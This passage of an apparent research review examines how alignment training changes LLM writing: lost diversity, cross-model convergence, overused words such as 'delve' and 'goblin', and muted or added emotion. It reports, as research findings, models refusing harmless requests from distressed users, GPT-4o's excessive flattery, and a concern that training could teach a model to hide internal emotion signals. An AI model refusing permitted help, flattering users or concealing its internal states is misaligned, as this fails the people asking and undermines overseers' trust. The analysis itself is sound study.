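Repetition within texts may also help explain the rise in word diversity. Base models tend to repeat a phrase over and over within one text, especially at low temperatures, and a story that does this gets a low EAD score however much it differs from other stories. At the settings its developers recommend, the base model's word diversity on story prompts rose to 0.36, so the low temperature in the main experiment explains some of the gap. The fall in semantic diversity is the firmer result, because the base model also scored slightly higher on that measure at the recommended settings.

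The NLI score fell only slightly, from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in the final Think model, so on balance the stories still contradicted each other. They may therefore have differed in details while sharing a theme or structure.

The trained models' stories were probably also better. GPT-4.1-mini chose both final models' stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons. An AI judge may favour the style that AI models share, but base models' stories often drift off topic or stop partway through, and few readers would want all of that variety.

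### Lost errors and lost alternatives

If a model used to give five different answers to a sum and now gives only the right one, the loss of variety is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separate this loss from a narrowing among correct answers by comparing the drop in semantic diversity over all answers with the drop over only the correct ones. Dividing the second drop by the first gives the share of the narrowing that remains after wrong answers are removed.

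The final Instruct model's results show how much this share varies. IFEval leaves the content largely open and counts an answer as correct if it meets a requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of programming problems.

| Task | All answers, base to final | Correct answers only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
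| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give shares of 83% for IFEval, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The IFEval figure is lower than their detailed results imply, but it leads to the same conclusion. The MBPP figure leads to a different conclusion, and it equals the share that comes from removing errors, so they may have swapped the two parts. On MBPP, the final Think model's result is 65%, which is similar to Instruct's.

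The base model's correct answers probably come from easier problems than Instruct's, because only 19% of its MBPP programs worked, compared with 38% of Instruct's. If easy problems allow fewer different solutions, the base model's diversity score for correct answers is too low and the table understates the narrowing.

Of the three tasks, IFEval is the closest to everyday writing because its answers are mostly ordinary prose. Nearly all the variety lost on IFEval was among answers that did what the user asked.

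Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good enough to use. They measure "effective semantic diversity", the diversity among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure than both SFT and base models, although they often scored lower than others on ordinary diversity measures, particularly after reinforcement learning.

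Both results can hold. Suppose a base model writes ten slogans and only three make sense, all of them different. A tuned model writes ten sensible slogans that contain five different ideas. The tuned model repeats itself more, but its user has five ideas to choose from instead of three. Karouzos and colleagues' results on HumanEval show the same advantage. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model produced at least one working program for 14% of the problems and Instruct did so for 98%.

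This reply to the complaint about lost variety is convincing for one person who wants several good options. It is less convincing when millions of people each ask once and take the first answer, because the similarity of those answers then matters more than the number of good options a patient user could collect. The threshold also needs scrutiny because, unlike whether a program runs, the quality of a story or a piece of advice depends on the judge. A judge that treats dialect as bad writing will exclude it before anyone measures variety.

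Users do not always want variety. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2026), Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues sort requests into eight types and specify what counts as a meaningful difference for each. Answers to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should not differ meaningfully, while answers to a mathematics problem may differ in their method and riddles in almost anything. They asked 22 people to judge whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully. AI judges given these criteria for each type of task had correlations of 0.90 or higher with the human judgments, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings and about 0.65 for vocabulary measures.

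By this standard, the 62% average loss in the Think line is a poor measure of harm, because it mixes mathematics with stories. The results for stories are better supported, because embedding distance correlated at 0.79 with human judgements in the creative writing category, within the range of the three AI judges (0.67 to 0.87). However, the study behind that correlation used a different embedding model and only 15 pairs of answers in each category.

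### Do different companies' models converge?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models would not restore much variety, because different models tend to give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. For each pair of different models, the average similarity between their answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one. Both models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

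The researchers also pooled all the answers to each request and picked the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from a single model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and argue that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two relevant answers to the same question would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, which is about the lower end of the range for answers from different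 models.

Some repetition remains after this correction, but less than the first comparison suggested. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests, which sampled each model repeatedly with a setting meant to increase variety. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models were completely indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25, so eight is closer to what distinct models would produce than to a full mixture.

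In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers formed two clusters when plotted, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label the comparisons in answers from 43 of the original models, and found that 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. Among 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80% used a river. The second cluster was mostly an artefact of the plot, but the answers still showed strikingly little variety.

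However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how many would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but dropped the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers their paid participants submitted.

Neither paper compares models before and after alignment training, so convergence between different companies' models does not by itself show that alignment training reduces variety. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open and suggest two possible causes, shared training data and text from one model ending up in another's training data. Other experiments trace some of the convergence to base models.

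## Which words are overused, and do human raters favour them?

Alignment training can also move a model's average style away from human writing, and this is easiest to see in individual words. The best-known example is "delve", which many readers now take as a sign that ChatGPT wrote a text.

Researchers can identify overused words by tracking their frequency in published writing before and after chat models became popular, or by comparing human and model texts written for the same task. The first method also picks up words that spread for other reasons, such as "omicron". The second shows how a model writes, but not whether people publish the result. Juzek and Ward (2024) combined both methods in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*

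Researchers searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. After setting aside words whose rise had an obvious explanation, they kept 50. They then had GPT-3.5 summarise about 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the human originals. GPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words, more than 500 times the average rate in PubMed. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so chat models probably sped up existing trends.

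### Looking for the cause

The overuse of "delves" is unlikely to come from simply copying the pretraining text. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Juzek and Ward checked likely sources: preprint abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection made up mostly of news. "Delves" never exceeded 3.2 uses per million words in any of them.

They also measured how uncertain two versions of Llama 2 were about the next word in each abstract. The base model was about equally uncertain on human abstracts (1.62) and GPT-3.5's (1.63). The chat version was more certain on both, especially GPT-3.5's (0.89, against 1.05 for the human ones). Because the two versions share an architecture, this suggests that alignment training caused the difference. However, the test measures uncertainty across the whole abstract, not just on the 21 words, and it cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference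 training.

Finally, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, only one of which contained words from the list. The 607 ratings showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that these participants already associated the word with AI. They also think that forcing GPT-3.5 to include particular words made some abstracts worse, so the experiment left the role of raters unresolved.

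### A larger rating experiment

Juzek and Ward (*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2025) tried again with a better design. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to Llama 3.2 3B Base and to Instruct, the same model after alignment training, and had both write continuations. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51 times in Instruct's. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves.

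As a check, they collected 32 words that earlier papers had described as typical of AI writing, including "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal", and found 28 of them on their own list. The list also had a few accidental entries, such as "radar", which Instruct picked up from abstracts about radar.

Juzek and Ward then imitated the rating task. They had Instruct generate hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They scored each version by adding up its listed words, giving more weight to words that had increased more between Base and Instruct. To keep participants from recognising AI vocabulary, they removed every version that contained "delve" or another of the 21 words from 2024. They then paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of similar length and kept 30 pairs with large gaps in score.

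AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used, so the researchers recruited 400 people from such countries, 90% of them in Africa. Many failed attention checks or answered too fast, which left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0%, not from 50%. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The result also varied by word. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced",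 participants chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

If the effect is real, raters can favour these words even when the content is nearly the same, but that does not show that Meta's raters did so or that they caused the overuse. Instruct had also gone through SFT, whose example answers can teach vocabulary directly. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, but they did not test this. It is also unclear how such a small preference could multiply a word's frequency. Theories of typicality bias (a preference for familiar wording) are partly meant to explain this.

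### Overuse that was already in the base model

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. They took a 50-word passage from each text and counted how many passages contained a given word. The share of passages containing "furthermore" was 7.7 percentage points higher for the tuned models than for humans, and the share containing "additionally" was 7.4 points higher. Most of this excess was absent from the base models.

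Alignment training did not create the excess of "suggest", by contrast. The excess was already 9.6 points in the base models and was 9.3 in the tuned models. Comparing only human and chatbot text would not have shown this.

The tuned model was closer to human writing than its base model in five of the six families when all words were counted, including "the" and "to", but further away in four of the six when only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted. Alignment training can therefore make a model's word use more human overall while still exaggerating the words readers notice. The researchers always took the most probable next word, which may make the models' habits look stronger than they are in everyday use.

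### Is "delve" African English?

There is little evidence for the popular explanation that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that raters in Africa passed it on to ChatGPT. The journalist Alex Hern put this forward in *The Guardian* in 2024. It is plausible, since AI companies have employed raters in Nigeria and Kenya.

In 2024 Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. Most of the samples contain only about a million words, too few to count a rare word reliably. Their 2025 experiment does not settle the question either, because most participants were African, there was no comparison group from elsewhere, and none of the abstracts contained "delve".

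Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, ran the most direct test. In March 2024 Remotasks, a rating platform owned by the contractor Scale AI, cut off workers in Nigeria. Meta released Llama 2 before the cutoff and Llama 3.1 four months after it. If Nigerian raters helped train only Llama 2, its chat version should have moved closer to Nigerian English. Chooi compared the frequencies of word pairs in each model's answers with those in a Nigerian and a US corpus, on a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

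| Model | Distance from Nigerian English, base to chat | Distance from US English, base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.691 to 0.695 | 0.706 to 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.692 to 0.709 | 0.706 to 0.722 |

Both chat models moved away from the Nigerian and US English corpora. Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian one, so Chooi's conclusion that it moved towards Nigerian English is true only relative to US English. Both base models were also closer to the Nigerian corpus before any rater was involved, perhaps because the two corpora contain different kinds of text.

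Contractions offer some support. Relative to its effect on Llama 3.1, alignment training pushed Llama 2 towards "it is" and "is not" and away from "it's". In Nigeria, formal English without contractions is a mark of education. But Meta has not confirmed that Nigerians rated Llama 2's answers, and the two models' SFT data may also differ.

The counts for "delve" itself are tiny. It was about four times as common in the Nigerian corpus as in the US one, but the Nigerian sample had only five word pairs containing it. Its count rose with alignment training from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1, so Llama 3.1 ended up using the word more even though it probably had no Nigerian raters. Chooi draws no conclusion about "delve" from these numbers, and it remains unproven that Nigerian raters explain its overuse.

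If it were true, preference training would have spread a regional feature around the world instead of removing it, which would be an odd case for critics of alignment training. Juzek and Ward note that linguistic influence has usually run from richer countries to poorer ones. The feature would still come from formal, educated English, so its spread would not help casual speech or less prestigious dialects. The spread could also harm the people whose English it came from. TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that Nigerians criticised the investor Paul Graham after he said that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT.

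### Grammar and rhetoric

Chat models also differ from people in how they build sentences. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, continue human texts, and measured 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), a classifier correctly identified the writer, either a human or one of six models, 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

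The tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. Reinhart and colleagues quote GPT-4o's description of a wrestler who "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". The tuned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "evaluation" from "evaluate". But the style is not quite academic. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI*, GPT-4o used passives that leave out who did something, such as "the samples were heated", at half the human rate.

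The researchers could compare base and tuned versions of Llama 3. The tuned versions differed more from human writing than the base versions did, and they shared features with GPT-4o. The difference from human writing persisted in larger models. The comparison does not show which training stage made the tuned versions less like human writing.

Some of the grammatical changes make writing less personal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people wrote themselves with essays written using a language model. The essays written using a model had 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives. The drop in pronouns reflects a move away from arguments based on the writer's own experience. Even when models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People revising their own essays changed the share of any part of speech by less than about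 5%.

These habits can change. *LLM style*, a set of research notes by Reinhart, describes a 2025 experiment by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko in which further training on real tweets greatly reduced the difference between model and human tweets.

### Counting names in stories

Characters' names are a useful test case because two characters either share a name or do not, so nobody has to judge whether two answers are similar. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They measured repetition as the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

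SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of named characters. If four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Leo and the other four each have a unique name, SR is (12 + 2) / 90, or about 0.16.

With no special instructions about names, the average SR was 0.073, and on average 21% of a model's characters had its most common name. In English, 18% of named characters were called Elara. Jacob, the most popular name in the US birth records that the researchers used, accounted for 0.7%. Birth records are an imperfect baseline because novelists don't pick names at random from the population, but Elara would be overused by any plausible baseline.

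The study does not compare the same models before and after alignment training, so it measures the habit but does not show where it came from. Other researchers have traced one such story cliché to training documents. The habit also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had an SR of 0.188 and favoured the name Elias, while GPT-5.4 Nano had an SR of 0.038 and favoured Mira.

### Habits that fade and habits that replace them

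Models' use of some of the best-known overused words had already changed by late 2024. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, but "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. They could not tell whether this was because OpenAI had intervened, because raters had grown tired of "delve", or partly because their own method reused GPT-3.5's summaries. Similarly, when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned Gemma 3's 20 most common names, the model began to overuse "Hemlock" and "Fitzwilliam".

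The clearest case in newer models is ChatGPT's use of "goblin", which rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company traced much of the rise to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. In training, the reward meant to encourage this personality's playful style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

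The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused model-written answers as SFT examples, and it found many examples containing "goblin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and used the words even more than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

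This is stronger evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit than any available for "delve", because OpenAI could inspect the reward directly. It is weak evidence about human raters, because OpenAI does not say that their judgements produced the reward. The reward was meant to make the model more playful, but it also gave the model a new stock phrase.

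## Does alignment training mute emotion?

The most detailed evidence that alignment training mutes emotion comes from short stories. In stories by the OLMo family of models, anger and surprise declined as training went on and ended well below their levels in human fiction. Stories by three other model families also became less emotional, but they started far above the human level and mostly ended near or above it. Results outside fiction are more mixed. Google's training made one of its Gemma models more likely to produce outbursts of despair.

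### Anger and surprise in fiction

Li and colleagues ran their story-continuation experiment with OLMo 32B on 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 that recruited writers produced from set prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can post. They told the chat versions to keep "the same tone, style, and narrative voice". These are the shares of sentences by main emotion for *The New Yorker*:

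| Emotion | Human authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust) | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
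| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The base model was far too emotional, but training overshot in the other direction and left less than half the human amount of conflict.

Almost all the conflict disappeared at SFT, while surprise and curiosity halved at DPO. The change of prompt format explains part of the drop at SFT but not the drop at DPO. Giving the base model the chat models' instruction as plain text lowered its combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 79% to 69%. The share after SFT was 37%, so the instruction accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop at SFT.

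The loss also varied by emotion. Sadness and fear ended slightly above the human level, and warmth slightly below it. But even when fear, sadness, joy and similar emotions were added to the count, 46% of the final model's sentences were emotional, compared with 63% of the human authors' sentences.

Li and colleagues give an example from the workshop stories, in which a painter wakes after a painted room has seemed to cross into real life. The base model continued with "Something was terribly wrong." The final model wrote that he "sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed". The human author had him smell bacon and guess that Paul was making breakfast. That sentence is not very dramatic, but 49% of the author's whole continuation was conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with 17% of the final model's. Li and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the pattern, so it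 isn't evidence of how often the pattern occurs.

The base model's 47% conflict is probably a poor measure of what pretraining teaches. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, against 16 for the human authors, which suggests that much of the text lacked normal sentence breaks. Li and colleagues attribute the excess to the many emotional genres on the web. That should have affected all three collections, but the base model's conflict was close to the human level in the workshop stories (12% against 11%) and on StoryStar (10% for both). Comparing the final model with human authors is safer because their sentences were similar in length.

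### Genres that come out alike

The amount of emotion in human writing differed widely across the three collections. Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity made up 41% of the total in *The New Yorker*, about 26% in the workshop stories and 23% on StoryStar, a range of 17.8 percentage points. The model's range was about 12 points after SFT, under 4 after DPO and 3.3 in the final version. The model therefore lost most of its remaining sensitivity to genre during preference training, even though it was instructed to keep the story's tone.

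Style narrowed in a similar way. The variance between *New Yorker* continuations was 0.84 times the human level after SFT, 0.49 after DPO and 0.52 after RLVR. The largest style distance (MMD) between genres was 0.61 for human authors and 0.01 for the final model, which supports the claim that outputs stop adapting to the genre.

How muted the final model looks depends on which human stories it is compared with. The effect was mild on amateur fiction from StoryStar, where 38.8% of the model's sentences were neutral, compared with 38.6% of the human ones, and its combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity was about six points below the human share. On *New Yorker* stories, that gap was 20 points.

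### Other model families

Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models. The table gives the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity before and after tuning, with the human share in brackets. The human figures vary slightly because the comparisons did not all use the same stories.

| Model | *The New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
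| OLMo 32B | 79.2% to 20.7% (41.0%) | 44.9% to 19.5% (26.5%) | 33.4% to 17.3% (23.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% to 38.9% (41.0%) | 43.8% to 29.1% (25.4%) | 30.0% to 28.6% (22.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% to 35.3% (37.2%) | 58.4% to 55.9% (25.4%) | 57.2% to 55.8% (22.6%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.1% to 32.8% (33.1%) | 48.0% to 27.9% (25.4%) | 46.9% to 24.9% (22.6%) |

The share fell in every case, but only OLMo overshot the human level. In the other three families, training mostly corrected an excess of emotion. Their tuned models ended within about two points of the human authors on *New Yorker* stories and above them on the other two collections. Llama's tuned version still wrote more than twice as much emotion as the amateurs did.

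However, a combined share can hide a loss in one of its parts. After SFT, OLMo's total was only four points below the human total, but it had half as much conflict, offset by extra surprise. The other families could have a similar imbalance.

### Flattening or good editing?

Perhaps alignment training cuts melodrama and smooths out erratic prose, as editors do. Li and colleagues raise this possibility and give two replies to it.

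They argue that the final model's writing was more muted than human writing, and farther from it than the base model's had been. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only by a small margin. The base model's share of neutral sentences was 15.5 points below the human level, and the final model's was 16.4 points above it. Conflict went from 27 points above the human level to 12 below, and surprise and curiosity went from 12 above to 8 below. Training overshot the human level on all three measures, but it brought the model closer to that level on the last two.

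The paper's better reply is that *The New Yorker* is professionally edited, and its stories have the most conflict of the three collections. If training worked like a good editor, it should have brought OLMo's writing closest to that magazine's. Instead, the final model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories had about as much emotion as its continuations of amateur fiction. Editors elsewhere might want calmer stories, though. Nobody asked readers whether they found the continuations flat, so the experiment shows that the text changed but not that it got worse.

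### Summaries that turn neutral

Missing emotion is easier to count as an error in a summary than in a story, because a summary has a source to match. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using only sources with clearly positive or negative sentiment. They used a sentiment classifier to compare summaries from the models after SFT with summaries from models that had also gone through RLHF or DPO.

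The variance of the scores was 0.210 after SFT and 0.184, 0.121 or 0.073 after RLHF, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. These are reductions of 12%, 42% and 65%, although Krasitskii and colleagues describe the reduction as 30–40%. DPO reduced the variance by 20% to 33%.

Two other results suggest that the lower variance reflects more neutral summaries rather than, say, equally angry ones. At the middle setting, the summaries matched the sentiment of their sources less closely than they had after SFT. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries rated the RLHF versions as less expressive, at 2.1 on average against 3.4.

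Their account of the cause is much less convincing. They split the training signal into the reward, the KL penalty and clipping (a limit on how far one update can move the model), and estimated how each affected emotional words. They conclude that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression. But the positive and negative shares they list add up to 1 for each component separately, so the 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own influence. The equivalent figures are 58% for the reward and 75% for clipping. These figures don't measure how much of the total suppression came from the penalty.

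The direction of the effect is also odd. The penalty pulls the model back towards the SFT version, whose summaries were more emotional, so a stronger penalty should preserve emotion. But Krasitskii and colleagues report that the strongest penalty gave the most neutral summaries. The result for a similar setting in DPO also runs against expectation. An error in the training code or the reporting seems at least as likely as a real effect.

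The study's proposed explanation is that a model under training avoids emotional words because they earn less predictable rewards. That is plausible, but it would mean that the reward causes the problem, not the penalty. The claim that languages with complex word endings are affected most is shaky, since Finnish and Hungarian summaries had more varied sentiment after RLHF than English ones. The study provides modest evidence that preference training makes summaries more neutral, but very little about why.

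### Training that adds emotion

Alignment training can also make a model more emotional. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave chat models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. An AI judge scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In the longest conversations, over 70% of the results from Gemma-3-27B scored 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. One Gemma reply apologised for its "absolutely abysmal performance", and the worst degenerated into capital letters and crying emoji.

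To find out where Gemma's frustration came from, Soligo and colleagues had Claude paraphrase the openings of 20 frustrated Gemma replies, then had base and chat models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families continue them. The base models' continuations showed frustration at broadly similar rates. Further training lowered the rate in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. When the opening of a puzzle answer was still neutral, 6% of the Gemma chat model's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the Qwen and OLMo chat models.

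In the story experiment, by contrast, tuning lowered the emotion in Gemma-3-12B's fiction from well above the human level to about that level. The two studies used different sizes of the model and measured different emotions, so they do not contradict each other. They suggest that the emotion a model gives to fictional characters can change independently of the emotion in its own replies.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-27B with DPO on just 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, each with a calm answer preferred to a frustrated one. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests, including on questions unrelated to puzzles. This is stronger causal evidence than any comparison of released checkpoints, because the researchers chose the training pairs and changed nothing else. Preference training can remove an emotion quickly and broadly if the preferred answers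 are calm, but pairs that favoured lively answers could presumably do the reverse.

### Emotion inside the model

A model may still process emotion when it writes calmly. Between reading a text and choosing the next word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can compute an emotion vector for sadness by averaging the activations over many sad texts and subtracting the average for other texts. The more the activations point in the direction of this vector, the more strongly the model represents sadness, whatever it goes on to write. This does not imply that the model feels anything.

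*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured how similar models' vectors for 20 emotions were to each other, once while the models wrote emotional stories and once while they read emotional passages. Lower similarity means a model separates the emotions more clearly.

| Model | Writing, base to tuned | Reading, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.633 to 0.441 | 0.668 to 0.596 |
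| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 to 0.493 | 0.630 to 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.439 to 0.442 | 0.597 to 0.601 |

Tuning did not make emotions harder to distinguish in either model family. The separation between emotions during writing became much clearer in the smaller Llama, slightly clearer in the larger one, and stayed the same in Mistral. Jeong interprets this to mean that alignment training changes a model's outward behaviour but leaves its underlying representation of emotion intact.

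The gain in Llama may only reflect better instruction-following. Jeong points out that a base model often fails to follow an instruction such as "write a sad story", so its "sad" activations may come from text that was not sad. Tuned models follow the instruction, so their vectors would look cleaner even if tuning had changed nothing about emotion. The figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning erases emotion from the model.

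Anthropic's researchers studied a much larger model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured them just before the model began its reply. They did this for the base model and the finished one. The two patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Alignment training strengthened the signals for words like "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and weakened those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The shift was much the same for both kinds of question, as if training had changed the model's general mood and not just its handling of hard cases. (The researchers assumed that each vector means the same thing in both versions of the model.)

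These results help explain how a model can represent an emotion without expressing it. To answer a furious customer calmly, a model has to represent the customer's anger. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses one set of vectors for the speaker's emotion and a nearly unrelated set for the other person's, so the customer's anger can be strongly represented while the reply stays calm. They also found a separate pattern for characters who hide an emotion, such as someone who remains polite when anger would be natural. A model trained on many novels already has what it needs to write a composed character, and alignment training mainly has to make that character the default.

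If so, much of the missing emotion may reflect the model's default style, and a user who asks for an angry speech could still get one. The OLMo experiment cannot settle this for fiction because its instruction specified the story's existing tone, not anger.

A model trained to express less emotion may still have strong emotion signals inside, probably depending on how it was trained. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising emotional language could teach a model to conceal these signals instead of reducing them. Soligo and colleagues checked for this in Gemma after their DPO training and found that the internal signs of negative emotion had fallen along with the outward ones.

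### When the user is the emotional one

Emotion in a user's message can also affect whether the model helps. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence or two of distress to requests from benchmarks that test refusals, leaving the requests themselves unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a real answer to 18.2% of the harmless requests without the distress and 21.4% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 5.7% to 22.9%.

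In one case, Llama was asked to help construct a fictional narrative that "may resemble a deception". When the request began with "My thoughts are calm", Llama gave a list of steps. When it began with "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed", Llama declined and suggested a mental health professional.

The Qwen result is large, but the Llama increase is only a handful of the 128 harmless requests and could be chance. Many of the requests also sound suspicious by design, so refusals are probably rarer in ordinary conversation. The experiment covers distress but not anger or excitement, and it has no base models for comparison. But it does show that someone who writes emotionally may have to rewrite the message more calmly to get the same help, a problem that a study of the model's own tone would miss.

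### Warmth and flattery

Many users complain that chatbots are too warm. Sofroniew and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread reports of excessive flattery. Such flattery is a counterexample to the claim that training reduces every kind of emotion. A more defensible claim is that training permits only a narrow range of emotions, including warmth.

Several results fit this version. In OLMo's *New Yorker* continuations, warmth rose from 1.5% in the base model to 5.6% in the final one, while conflict fell sharply. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude twelve messages about everything from a baby's first steps to a break-in, the "loving" vector was active before every reply. Miao and colleagues found that some replies to distressed users acknowledged the emotion but never answered the question.

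Models differ in which emotions they still express after training. When told it was "basically perfect", the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began by saying it was flattered, while the finished version replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". Training moved Claude away from cheerful flattery, whereas users reported the opposite with GPT-4o. Gemma's replies drifted into despair. The evidence that training removes an emotion is strongest for hostility. OLMo lost most of its conflict, Claude's "spiteful" signal weakened, and even Gemma's outbursts were largely directed at itself.

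None of these studies measured whether a model's warmth varies with the user's message, as a person's would. A person might answer bad news with sympathy and a joke with another joke. A model that was equally gentle with both would have a narrow register even if its replies expressed strong emotion. To test this, researchers would need to send each checkpoint messages that vary in emotion and compare its replies with human ones.

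Developers may also find it hard to remove flattery without making a model colder. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude agreed with users more readily when they strengthened its "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors, and became harsher when they weakened them.

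## Do aligned models write in minority dialects?

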